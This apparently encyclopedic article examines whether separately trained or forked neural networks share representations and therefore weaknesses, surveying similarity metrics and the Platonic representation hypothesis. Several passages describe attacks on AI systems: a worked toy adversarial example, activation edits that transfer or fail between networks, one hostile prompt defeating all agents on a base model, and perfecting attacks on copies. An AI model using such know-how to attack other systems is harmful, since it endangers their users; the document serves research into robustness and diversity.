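# Representational convergence between neural networks as a limit on the diversity of copied digital minds

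## Copied minds and the question of shared weaknesses

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to represent the same inputs in similar ways. It matters for the safety of digital minds, which are minds that run as software, whether AI systems or emulations of human brains. Anyone who can run such a mind can copy it, and every copy has the flaws of the original. Designers can train the copies differently so that no single flaw defeats them all, but this may improve safety less than they hope if the copies still develop similar internal representations.

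Some writers use "digital mind" more narrowly. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, defines it as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The wider sense is more useful here because consciousness makes no difference to the problem of shared flaws.

### Why exact copies fail together

An AI system's learned knowledge is stored in a file of numbers, and any suitable computer that loads the file runs the same system. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, contrasted this with biology in the abstract for his 2023 Schwartz Reisman Institute lecture, *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?* Digital hardware uses a lot of energy and needs precise manufacture, but it allows exactly the same model to run on physically different machines. A system that computes using the quirks of its particular hardware,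 as biological systems do, loses its knowledge when that hardware dies and can pass it on only by teaching, which is slow.

Exact copying of AI models is already routine. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same unchanging model file. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that some instances exist only for a single job. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists cloning and forking among the reasons it is hard to count individuals.

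In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) examines how cheap copying might affect emulated people. Every copy starts with the motives, loyalties and dispositions of the saved state it was made from. An owner could save a worker at peak alertness, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. A government could copy one saved state billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police. Copies might later drift apart as their experiences differed. Shulman treats this drift as something to prevent by replacing each copy, after a short spell of work, with a fresh one from the same state.

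Shulman's scenario does include varied training, as a way to find a better worker. Thousands or millions of copies go through different kinds of education, the best performers become the template for the next generation, and the owner deletes the rest, which makes the population uniform again. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that one version could serve every purpose. Copies that adapt to different tasks may have no easy way to merge again, and the best all-rounder may be much worse at each task than the specialist. But Hanson too expected all the workers in a given range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation. On either view, the economics favor large blocks of identical minds, and anyone who wants diversity for security will probably have to pay extra for it.

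Shulman wrote about loyalty and coordination, but an attacker could make equally good use of his proposed loyalty check, which puts copies through exhaustive tests and staged situations and monitors their software as it runs. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that someone could experiment on exact copies to identify psychological vulnerabilities and perfect attacks, then apply those attacks to "an entire copy clan". It also suggests that cyberattacks might favor one-to-many assaults on shared vulnerabilities, so that much of the expected damage could come from rare but very large events. The copy-clan argument concerns exact copies, and extending it to copies deliberately trained to differ requires further premises, which are the ones in dispute.

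Exact copies share the same weaknesses, and showing this requires no evidence about neural networks. A program that starts from the same state and receives the same input gives the same output, so an input that defeats one copy defeats every copy. In practice, copies can respond differently for two reasons. Language models' output is usually partly random, so copies have the same probability of failing but may not all fail at once. If a million copies receive an attack that works a third of the time on one copy, it will defeat about a third of them. A copy that has worked for a month may also have memories that the others lack, so it is in a different state when it receives the same message.

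Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different intentions send it messages. A mistaken decision can therefore affect everyone who sends a similar message. Copies are also poor checks on one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls it "monoculture collapse" when one hostile prompt triggers every agent built on the same model. The agents' answers then look reliable because they all agree.

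### A network small enough to follow by hand

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into output numbers through a series of steps called layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. The number it passes on is its activation. The list of all the activations in a layer is called an activation vector, and it is the network's representation of the input at that layer.

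Network A is a toy network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. The photographs have 10,000 pixels each, with brightness values between 0 and 1. The network has one layer between the pixels and the output, with two units, a cat unit and a dog unit. One photograph of a cat gives the activation vector (3, 1), and one of a dog gives (1, 3). The output is the cat unit's activation minus the dog unit's, and a positive output means "cat". The output is 2 for the cat and −2 for the dog.

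Training sets the weights. They begin as random numbers from a generator, and a number called the random seed starts the generator. A training program then repeatedly feeds in labeled photographs, measures the error and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works, usually on a smaller set of data chosen for a particular purpose.

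An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the classic kind, in which some pixels are made very slightly darker and others very slightly lighter. People don't notice the changes, but the classifier very confidently gives a nonsensical answer. This works because the small changes add up. Suppose every pixel's weight into A's cat unit is either 0.03 or −0.03. An attacker who knows the weights shifts each pixel by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the cat unit's activation by only 0.0003, but 10,000 of them lower it by 3. If the dog unit's weights follow an unrelated pattern, the shifts roughly cancel out there. The vector goes from (3, 1) to (0, 1), the output from 2 to −1, and the answer from "cat" to "dog". An attacker targeting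 a language model inserts, deletes or replaces a few pieces of text instead.

### Two ways to make copies differ

Software engineers have long had a remedy for the flaws that identical programs share. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes how a defender produces many variants of one program that differ in memory layout, machine instructions or the interface to the operating system, so that an exploit tuned for one variant fails on the rest. Few defenders use the technique widely, because it takes specialist skill and a scheme designed for one application rarely suits another.

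Every variant of such a program still does the same job, because the engineer has changed only incidental details on which the exploit relied. Nobody can yet do this with confidence for a large network because, as *How to Count AIs* notes, hardly anyone knows what its billions of weights mean, even though anyone may examine them. A designer of digital minds therefore uses a cruder method, varying the training history and hoping that the flaws vary with it. The training history is everything that shaped the network in training: the starting weights, the data and their order, the objective, and the random noise.

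This remedy can use either separately trained networks or forked copies. Separately trained networks start from different random weights and share no trained ancestor. Forked copies start as exact copies of one trained network, and their owner then trains them further in different ways. Training a thousand minds from scratch requires a thousand full training runs. Forking is far cheaper because the original network is already trained, but each fork starts with all of the original's flaws, which the later training has to remove or change.

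An emulation has no training run that an engineer could repeat from a new seed. Emulations of different people would be the closest equivalent to separately trained emulations, and copies of one person that were then educated differently would be the closest to forks.

Findings about one form of the remedy do not settle questions about the other. When separately trained networks resemble each other, something about learning must have made them similar, whereas forks may be similar only because they were copied from the same network. The distinction between separately trained networks and forks is less clear in practice than in the definitions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* puts the risk of joint failure highest for agents on the same base model, but adds that different base models often have overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar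 training methods.

In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose a measure well suited to judging how much either form achieves. It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. Suppose an attacker wants to defeat 90% of 1,000 minds, each of which has some weakness. If the minds are exact copies, one attack is enough and the score is 0.001. If no attack works on more than one mind, the attacker needs 900 attacks and the score is 0.9. Varied training is useful to the extent that it raises this score.

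Counting differently built minds does not determine the score. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that a diverse set of models need not have diverse vulnerabilities. In their experiment with small networks that recognize handwritten digits, a pool with mixed architectures scored substantially higher than pools with a single architecture, whether those pools varied only the starting weights or also the data and training method.

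### The argument in three links

The case that varied training would leave digital minds with common weaknesses anyway runs as follows:

- Convergence: minds with different training histories still come to represent inputs in similar ways.
- Common weakness: minds with similar representations have weaknesses in common.
- Transfer: an attacker can use a weakness found in one mind on the others.

Any of these can fail while the other two hold, and the toy network is enough to show how.

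Suppose training from another seed yields a network B with the same two units in the opposite order. The cat photograph now gives (1, 3) and the dog photograph (3, 1). The lists differ, but the distance between cat and dog is the same in both networks, so A and B have converged. Researchers can compare representations using such patterns of distance, as *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, from the Swiss university EPFL, explains for general readers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that real networks are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality, a thesis that EPFL researchers have since complicated.

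Good performance does not require convergence. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews work on model multiplicity, the finding that for many tasks, numerous models are equally accurate but make conflicting predictions about particular people. Ordinary training often does not produce this variety without deliberate steps. Where convergence occurs, it could therefore result from current training methods or from the task itself, and designers might be able to prevent it only in the first case.

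Two networks can represent every photograph in a test set identically and still have different weaknesses. Suppose a network C gives the same activation vectors as A for every ordinary photograph but computes them with different pixel weights. This is possible because ordinary photographs are a minute fraction of the patterns that 10,000 pixels can form, and two sets of weights can agree on that fraction and disagree elsewhere. The attacker's altered image lies slightly outside that fraction, so C may respond to the 10,000 small shifts quite differently from A and still answer "cat".

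*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models from different providers give identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and concludes that counting providers may overstate diversity. Similar representations might cause this, but so might errors in shared training data. Even if a designer could prevent convergence, copied minds might therefore still share weaknesses.

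Whether an attack on A also works on B depends on the kind of attack. The altered photograph that fools A also fools B, since B has the same pixel weights in a different order. But an attacker with access to A's internals could instead subtract 3 from the first number in its activation vector, which turns (3, 1) into (0, 1) and changes the answer from "cat" to "dog". In B, the first number belongs to the dog unit, so the same subtraction turns (1, 3) into (−2, 3). The output rises from 2 to 5, and B still answers "cat", by a wider margin. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports a similar contrast in real networks, where attacks on the input tend to transfer and attacks on internal activations mostly do not, unless the two networks' representations have very similar geometry.

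All of the evidence on these links comes from present-day networks and living brains, so any conclusion about future digital minds is an inference. How safe that inference is depends on the kind of mind. An AI system trained by some descendant of today's methods would share a good deal with the networks in the experiments. An emulation would take its representations from a brain shaped by evolution and one person's life, so comparisons between human brains are more relevant to it. The kind of weakness also matters, because Bostrom and Shulman had psychological vulnerabilities in mind, while many of the experiments measure whether a classifier mislabels a picture. Causing that error is very different from changing the loyalties of a mind that can stop, reconsider and ask someone else.

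## Similarity scores for pairs of networks

Researchers test whether two networks have converged by running the same inputs through both, recording the activations at one layer of each, and reducing the two sets of activations to a single score. Several such scores are in use, and they can give completely different results for the same pair of networks because each counts some differences and ignores others.

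### Why comparing unit with unit fails

Networks A and B have the same cat unit and dog unit in opposite order, so comparing the first unit of one with the first unit of the other, then the second with the second, and so on, would wrongly suggest that the networks differ. The order of the units is arbitrary and depends on the starting weights. As Li, Yosinski and colleagues explain in *Convergent Learning* (2015), anyone can shuffle the units in a layer, shuffle their outgoing weights to match, and get an equivalent network.

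Rotation is harder to spot. Suppose one unit in a network D carries the sum of A's two activations, and another carries the dog activation minus the cat activation. (D's layer passes on negative totals instead of replacing them with zero.) The cat photograph goes from (3, 1) in A to (4, −2) in D, and the dog photograph goes from (1, 3) to (4, 2). D has no cat unit or dog unit, but both of A's activations can be recovered from it. Half of D's first number minus its second is A's cat activation, and half their sum is A's dog activation. On a graph, D's points are A's points rotated by 45 degrees and spread out by a factor of about 1.4.

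A useful score has to ignore the order of the units, and probably rotation too. But a score can't detect the differences it ignores, so researchers have disagreed about how much it should ignore.

### From matched units to matched directions

Li and colleagues began with the strictest option, which ignores only the order of the units and the size of their activations. They trained four copies of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, from different random starting weights on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. The four networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then measured the correlation between each unit's activation and that of every unit in the same layer of another network. A correlation of 1 means that the two activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that their changes are unrelated.

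Many units correlated almost perfectly with a unit in the other network, but many others had no close match. In the first layer, 17% of the units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

Some of these unmatched units may be side effects of the method. If one network uses six units to represent human faces and the other uses five, one-to-one pairing leaves one unit unmatched even though both groups represent the same thing. Li and colleagues therefore also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of a few units in the other network. This worked fairly well with an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor even with every unit available, and the researchers did not know why. They concluded that networks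 reliably share some features but not others, and that small groups of units often represent the same thing even where the individual units differ.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, gave up on individual units and compared directions. A direction is any weighted sum of a layer's units, such as "dog minus cat". Their method has two steps:

1. Find the directions along which the layer's activations vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variation. The rest is mostly noise.
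2. Search for the direction in one network and the direction in the other that correlate most strongly across the inputs. Then find the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until the smaller layer has no directions left.

The second step is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique from the 1930s. The SVCCA score is the average of the correlations it produces. These correlations stay the same under rotation, stretching of individual units or any other reversible linear mixing. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, Raghu and colleagues found that 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 units in a layer.

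If a layer relies almost entirely on 25 directions, an average that counts every direction equally mostly measures directions the layer barely uses. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) showed that many directions keep changing after a network's performance has leveled off, which suggests that they are noise. The paper introduced projection-weighted CCA, which weights each direction by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for. One minus the weighted average gives a distance between the two layers.

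Morcos and colleagues used this distance in three experiments on CIFAR-10. In the first, they trained five networks on the correct labels and five on scrambled labels, with the same scrambling for all five. A network can fit scrambled labels only by memorizing the photographs. The early layers were equally similar in both groups. In the later layers, the networks with correct labels were much more alike than the networks with scrambled labels, which resembled each other no more than they resembled the networks with correct labels. Learning something real about the photographs therefore made the networks more similar, but even the networks with correct labels still differed considerably in their later layers, and Morcos and colleagues called their solutions "quite diverse".

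The second experiment varied the number of units per layer. Wider networks were more similar to each other and more accurate. The correlation between distance and test accuracy was −0.96, although width could be causing the changes in both.

For the third, they compared 200 networks with the same architecture but different starting weights and learning rates. The networks fell into five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes to the weights. Many of the networks had similar accuracy, so an ordinary test would have missed the difference. Earlier work had grouped the same networks by how well they withstood the deletion of units. Those groups were almost identical to the five clusters, so in this case, at least, networks with different representations also differed in how well they withstood damage.

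### Comparing pairs of inputs

CCA has a serious flaw, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, some weighted sum of the units can reproduce any pattern of responses. CCA then always finds perfect correlations, so the score is the same whatever the networks have learned. Any other score that is unaffected by all reversible linear mixing of the units has the same problem. Real layers often have thousands of units, so a test can easily have too few inputs.

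Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two resulting tables of similarities, so it never has to match units or directions. Neuroscientists compared brains this way long before CKA. Reordering the units, rotating the representation or rescaling all of it equally doesn't change the CKA score, but stretching individual units does.

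Suppose that A and a new network, E, give these activation vectors for four photographs:

| Photograph | Network A | Network E |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | (9, 1) | (6, 0) |
| Cat 2 | (9, 2) | (9, 2) |
| Cat 3 | (6, 0) | (9, 1) |
| Dog | (0, 9) | (0, 9) |

Networks A and E differ only in that cat 1 and cat 3 have changed places. To compare the photographs within each network, first subtract each unit's average, which is 6 for the first unit and 3 for the second in both networks. In A this leaves (3, −2) for cat 1, (3, −1) for cat 2, (0, −3) for cat 3 and (−6, 6) for the dog. The similarity of two photographs is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For cats 1 and 2 in A, it is 3 × 3 + (−2) × (−1) = 11. For cat 1 and the dog it is −30, and for the dog and itself it is 72. In E, these three similarities are 3, −18 and 72.

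Doing this for every pair gives a four-by-four table for each network. If Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of inputs i and j in the first network and Lᵢⱼ their similarity in the second, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all the entries in the table. The top of the fraction is 9,034. Both sums under the root are 9,466, so the bottom is 9,466 too, and CKA is 0.95. Networks B and D would each score exactly 1 against A, because reordering leaves the table of similarities unchanged and D's rotation and enlargement only double every entry.

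The score of 0.95 comes almost entirely from the dog, because entries involving it contribute 8,496 of the 9,034 in the numerator. Both networks place the dog far from the cats, and this agreement outweighs their disagreement about which cats resemble each other.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten convolutional networks, a common design for images, which had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each score to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time. Projection-weighted CCA was correct 11.1% of the time, SVCCA at best 15.1% and plain CCA at best 10.6%, roughly the same as guessing among about ten layers. The gap was much smaller for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, where every score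 did clearly better than guessing.

Kornblith and colleagues used this test to evaluate the scores rather than the networks. They assumed that networks trained from different seeds should be similar, and preferred the score that showed this. A high CKA between two such networks is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, since researchers adopted CKA partly because it gives high values in these cases. The 99.3% result is still informative. A score that was equally high for every pair of layers could not identify the right layer, so corresponding layers must have something distinctive in common.

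The networks share mainly the few directions along which activations vary most. In the second-to-last layer, which had 64 units, two networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has ten categories. This largely reconciles the result with that of Morcos and colleagues, because CKA gives most of the weight to the large shared directions, whereas CCA-type scores give more to the smaller ones, where the networks differ. The smaller directions may matter a good deal for security, because a direction that barely varies across ordinary photographs could vary a lot once an attacker alters pixels, and CKA computed on ordinary photographs would give it almost no weight.

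### Comparing nearest neighbors

Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend toward alignment when they tested their hypothesis of a shared model of reality with CKA. They argued that CKA is too strict because it counts exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They instead used mutual nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN), which measures only whether two networks represent the same inputs as most alike.

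For each input i, find the k inputs closest to it in the first network, and call this set Nᵢ. Call the corresponding set in the second network Mᵢ. With n inputs in total, the score is

mKNN = (1/n) × Σ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| / k

where |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| is the number of neighbors that the two sets have in common. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that only the identity of the neighbors counts. One network could place them ten times farther away than the other without affecting the score.

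With k = 1, A and E score zero because they disagree about every photograph's nearest neighbor. In A, the nearest neighbors of cat 1, cat 2, cat 3 and the dog are, in that order, cat 2, cat 1, cat 1 and cat 3. In E, they are cat 3, cat 3, cat 2 and cat 1. With k = 2, each cat's neighbors are the other two cats in both networks, and the dog has one of its two neighbors in common, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4, or about 0.88. With k = 3, every other photograph is a neighbor, so the score has to be 1. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) makes the same point about real data, where mKNN approaches 1 as k nears the size of the whole set. Huh and colleagues used k = 10.

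Even unrelated networks share some neighbors by chance. With four photographs and k = 2, random neighbors would score 0.67 on average, which makes 0.88 much less impressive. Null calibration corrects for this by comparing the score with the score that shuffled inputs would give.

The same two networks thus score 0.95, 0 or 0.88, and all three numbers are correct. CKA is high because both networks separate cats from dogs, and mKNN at k = 1 is zero because they differ in which cats they represent as most similar. Scores rarely differ this much for real networks. When Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with a range of scores, most of the scores ranked the pairs in much the same way. The choice of score matters more for interpreting a particular number. For shared weaknesses, what the number implies depends on the error an attacker wants to cause. Making a mind mistake a cat for a dog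 involves a large difference that both networks represent similarly, but mistaking one person for another could depend on fine distinctions that the networks represent differently.

### When alignment appears and where it gives out

Most of these experiments compared networks after training had finished, on inputs like those in the training data. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) also examined networks before training had finished and on inputs unlike the training data. They trained pairs of convolutional networks in four architectures on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, with only the seed differing within each pair. They measured how well one network's activations predicted the other's under three rules. The strictest allowed only reordering the units, the next allowed rotations and reflections, and the loosest allowed any linear mixing.

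Rotation did nearly as well as unrestricted mixing, so these networks had nearly the same geometry. Reordering alone did worse, but better than chance. In one ImageNet architecture it gave correlations between 0.20 and 0.72, depending on the layer, and these generally fell when the researchers first rotated one network at random. Individual units in different convolutional networks therefore correspond to some extent. Those in vision transformers did not, since a random rotation made no difference to their scores. Some attacks edit a network's activations directly, like the subtraction that fooled A and not B. To reuse such an edit on another vision transformer, an attacker would first have to work out how the two representations are rotated relative to each other.

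The networks reached nearly all of their eventual alignment within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), well before accuracy peaked. Similarly, in pairs of small language models from the Pythia family, alignment peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then held steady or fell slightly, while the models kept improving at predicting text up to 300 billion tokens.

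Kapoor and colleagues concluded that most of the convergence comes from the statistics of the data and the built-in tendencies of the architecture. Huh and colleagues had instead proposed that networks become alike because a hard task has only a few good solutions. The new evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because one pass through ImageNet covers more than a million photographs and the researchers did not determine when during that pass the alignment arose. They also acknowledge that their scores may miss subtle changes later in training. If they are right, though, a designer who gives copied minds different training only after a shared early phase would be acting after most of the similarity had formed.

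In their last experiment, they showed the ImageNet networks 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and pictures with false colors or heavy noise. The early layers stayed about as closely aligned as they had been on ordinary photographs, probably because they detect edges and textures, which are much the same everywhere. The later layers stayed close on the sets where the networks' accuracy held up, but drifted apart on the others, most of all where accuracy was lowest.

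An attacker can choose unusual inputs and has good reason to, so a score computed on ordinary photographs measures similarity where attacks are least likely. The drift suggests that minds which agree about familiar things may react differently to strange ones, which is encouraging for anyone who wants diversity. But none of the 17 sets contained adversarial examples, whose tiny changes enter through the early layers, where the networks remain most alike. Two networks can also represent a strange picture differently and both get it wrong. The experiment therefore shows that similarity on ordinary inputs does not extend to all inputs, but it does not show whether the networks share weaknesses.

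### What can inflate a score

Even on ordinary photographs, similarity scores may be too high, because features often appear together. In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (2022), a companion article to his research, Haydn Jones imagines one network with a unit that detects cat ears and another with a unit that detects cat tails. Photographs that show a cat's ears usually show its tail too, so the units correlate strongly and CKA is high, although the networks rely on entirely different evidence and an attacker who hid the ears would fool only the first.

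Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, found a way to separate such features. They take a photograph of, say, a toucan and adjust its pixels until one network's activations match those it produces for a photograph of a cat. If that network responds only to tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat's ears, because adding ears would not bring the activations any closer. They then run the altered pictures through both networks and compute CKA as usual. Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on the altered pictures.

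The true overlap probably lies between the two figures. Ordinary photographs exaggerate it because ears and tails appear together in them. The altered pictures may understate it, because a toucan with a cat's tail is an unusual input, and Kapoor and colleagues found that later layers diverge on unusual inputs in general.

Similarities among the inputs can also inflate the scores. If two photographs have similar pixels, almost any network will represent them similarly, whatever it has learned. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a version of CKA that removes the similarity explained by the raw inputs. Five networks trained from different seeds still showed evidence of convergence under the corrected score, with each layer most similar to the layer in the same position in the other networks.

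Jones and colleagues also found that networks hardened against attack resemble each other more. A 2025 follow-up, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, reports that the effect varies between datasets and that the networks' predictions do not converge.

### What a high score leaves open

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) examined how much two networks can differ in practice while scoring as similar. They deleted directions one at a time from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those along which the layer's activations varied least. After each deletion, they computed the distance between the altered layer and the original, and compared it with the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different seeds.

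The damaged layer's CKA score stayed closer to the original than that of the same layer in a differently seeded network until 97% of the directions had been deleted. By then, a simple classifier that used the layer to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Two networks can therefore be as similar under CKA as differently seeded networks normally are, even though one lacks much of the information in the other. Projection-weighted CCA detected the damage sooner, after about 55% of the directions had been deleted, but it was too sensitive to the choice of seed. It placed the seventh layers of two differently seeded models farther apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. An older measure based on finding the best rotation fell between the two on the deletion test and performed most consistently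 overall.

A high CKA on a varied set of inputs is good evidence that two networks make the same broad distinctions, such as between cats and dogs. It does not show that one network could use the other's representation. Model stitching tests that directly by joining parts of the two networks. No score computed on ordinary inputs can rule out a network like C, which would score 1 against A but could still resist the attack that fools A.

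Networks that differ only in their seed can vary widely in their accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Ding and colleagues also tested whether pairs with less similar representations of familiar inputs had larger gaps in this accuracy. This held on some tests, but on one especially hard set, none of the similarity scores predicted the gaps better than chance.

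## The Platonic representation hypothesis and the dispute over its evidence

Most of the comparisons so far were between networks that shared an architecture and a dataset. In 2024 Huh and colleagues hypothesized that even neural networks with different objectives, different data and different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". If they are right, varied training would do little to change how copied minds represent the world, and even less as the minds became more capable. Four groups re-examined the evidence in 2026, and they disagree about what is converging.

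### What the hypothesis claims

A statistical model of reality, in this sense, captures how likely events are, separately and together. A photograph and its caption are two partial records of the same event. Networks trained on either photographs or captions have to learn something about the events behind them, so Huh and colleagues expect them to end up with similar representations. The name compares training data to the shadows on the wall in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all that the prisoners see of the world.

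The hypothesis goes further than what Huh and colleagues call the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks represent the world in the same way. It adds that the shared representation reflects reality.

Huh and colleagues showed how this could happen in a simplified world, where every observation corresponds to exactly one event. A network learns by judging whether two observations come from nearby moments or unrelated ones. It does this best when the similarity of their activation vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

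PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their individual probabilities. Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of all moments and occur together in 0.1%. Unrelated events would coincide in 0.01%, so the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. These probabilities are the same whether a network receives images of the flash or the word "lightning". An image network and a text network would therefore learn the same table of similarities.

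Huh and colleagues ran a small test on real data using colors. They arranged the colors by how often two colors appear within four pixels of each other in photographs, and separately by how similarly language models represent sentences containing the color words. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colors.

Huh and colleagues concede that their proof strictly holds only when observations correspond one to one with events, which is rarely true of real observations. For example, a photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description may not capture what it is like to see a total solar eclipse. In such cases, they suggest, two networks will align only up to a limit set by the information their data share.

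### The original experiments

In the first experiment, Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on 19 image-classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a model did at least 80% as well as the best of the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured the average mKNN within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places. The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

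Of the 78 models, 49 were small networks with the same architecture, each trained on a different dataset, and some of those datasets contained synthetic images. If these networks made up most of the weaker groups, their varied training data, as well as their lower competence, could explain why the models in those groups had less in common.

The second experiment compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The mKNN score measured what share of an image's ten nearest neighbors had captions that were also among the ten nearest to its own caption. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that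 aligned better with the vision models also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Among the vision models, the CLIP models had the highest alignment, which is unsurprising because they were trained on images paired with text.

The trend was clear, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that score, the two models agreed on an average of between one and two of an image's ten nearest neighbors. Unrelated models would agree on about 0.1 neighbors on average, so the agreement was more than chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

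They also conceded that robotics has shown no comparable convergence, and that a system built for one narrow task may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with a general picture of reality. They acknowledged that researchers tend to build systems that imitate people and suit the available hardware, which could make networks alike even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. Designers of copied minds might be able to prevent convergence that arises this way.

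### Why bigger networks score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, for many similarity scores, the score unrelated networks would get by chance rises with network size. Bigger networks also tend to perform better, so this rise can look like convergence.

One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. When a layer has many units and the test has few inputs, some patterns of activation will match across networks by accident. For CKA, the chance level grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after someone has randomly shuffled the inputs of one network:

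average CKA = √(P₁ × P₂) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs, and P₁ and P₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two layers. A layer's effective number of dimensions is small if a few directions account for most of its variation. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers will score about 0.10 on average if each varies equally along 100 directions, and about 0.49 if each varies equally along 500. For networks A and E in the previous section, which scored 0.95 on four photographs, the chance level is 0.38.

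The chance level of mKNN does not depend on width. If two networks are unrelated, each of the other n − 1 inputs has a k/(n − 1) probability of being among the second network's k nearest neighbors, so the average score is also k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, it is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so researchers usually compare every possible pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304. The highest of 2,304 random numbers will usually exceed the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the activations with random numbers, which share no structure. The highest CKA still rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

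Their remedy, null calibration, corrects for both effects:

1. Compute the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer. Then repeat the whole calculation, including the search.
3. Do this many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their tests on artificial data.
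4. Sort the real score and the shuffled scores together from lowest to highest, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
5. Convert the real score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace any negative result with zero.

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. Two identical representations still score 1.

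Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between a pair's CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the older measure based on finding the best rotation, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, which measures shared neighbors, it stayed near 0.85. The trends in CKA and Procrustes distance were therefore largely a result of size, though some correlation remained.

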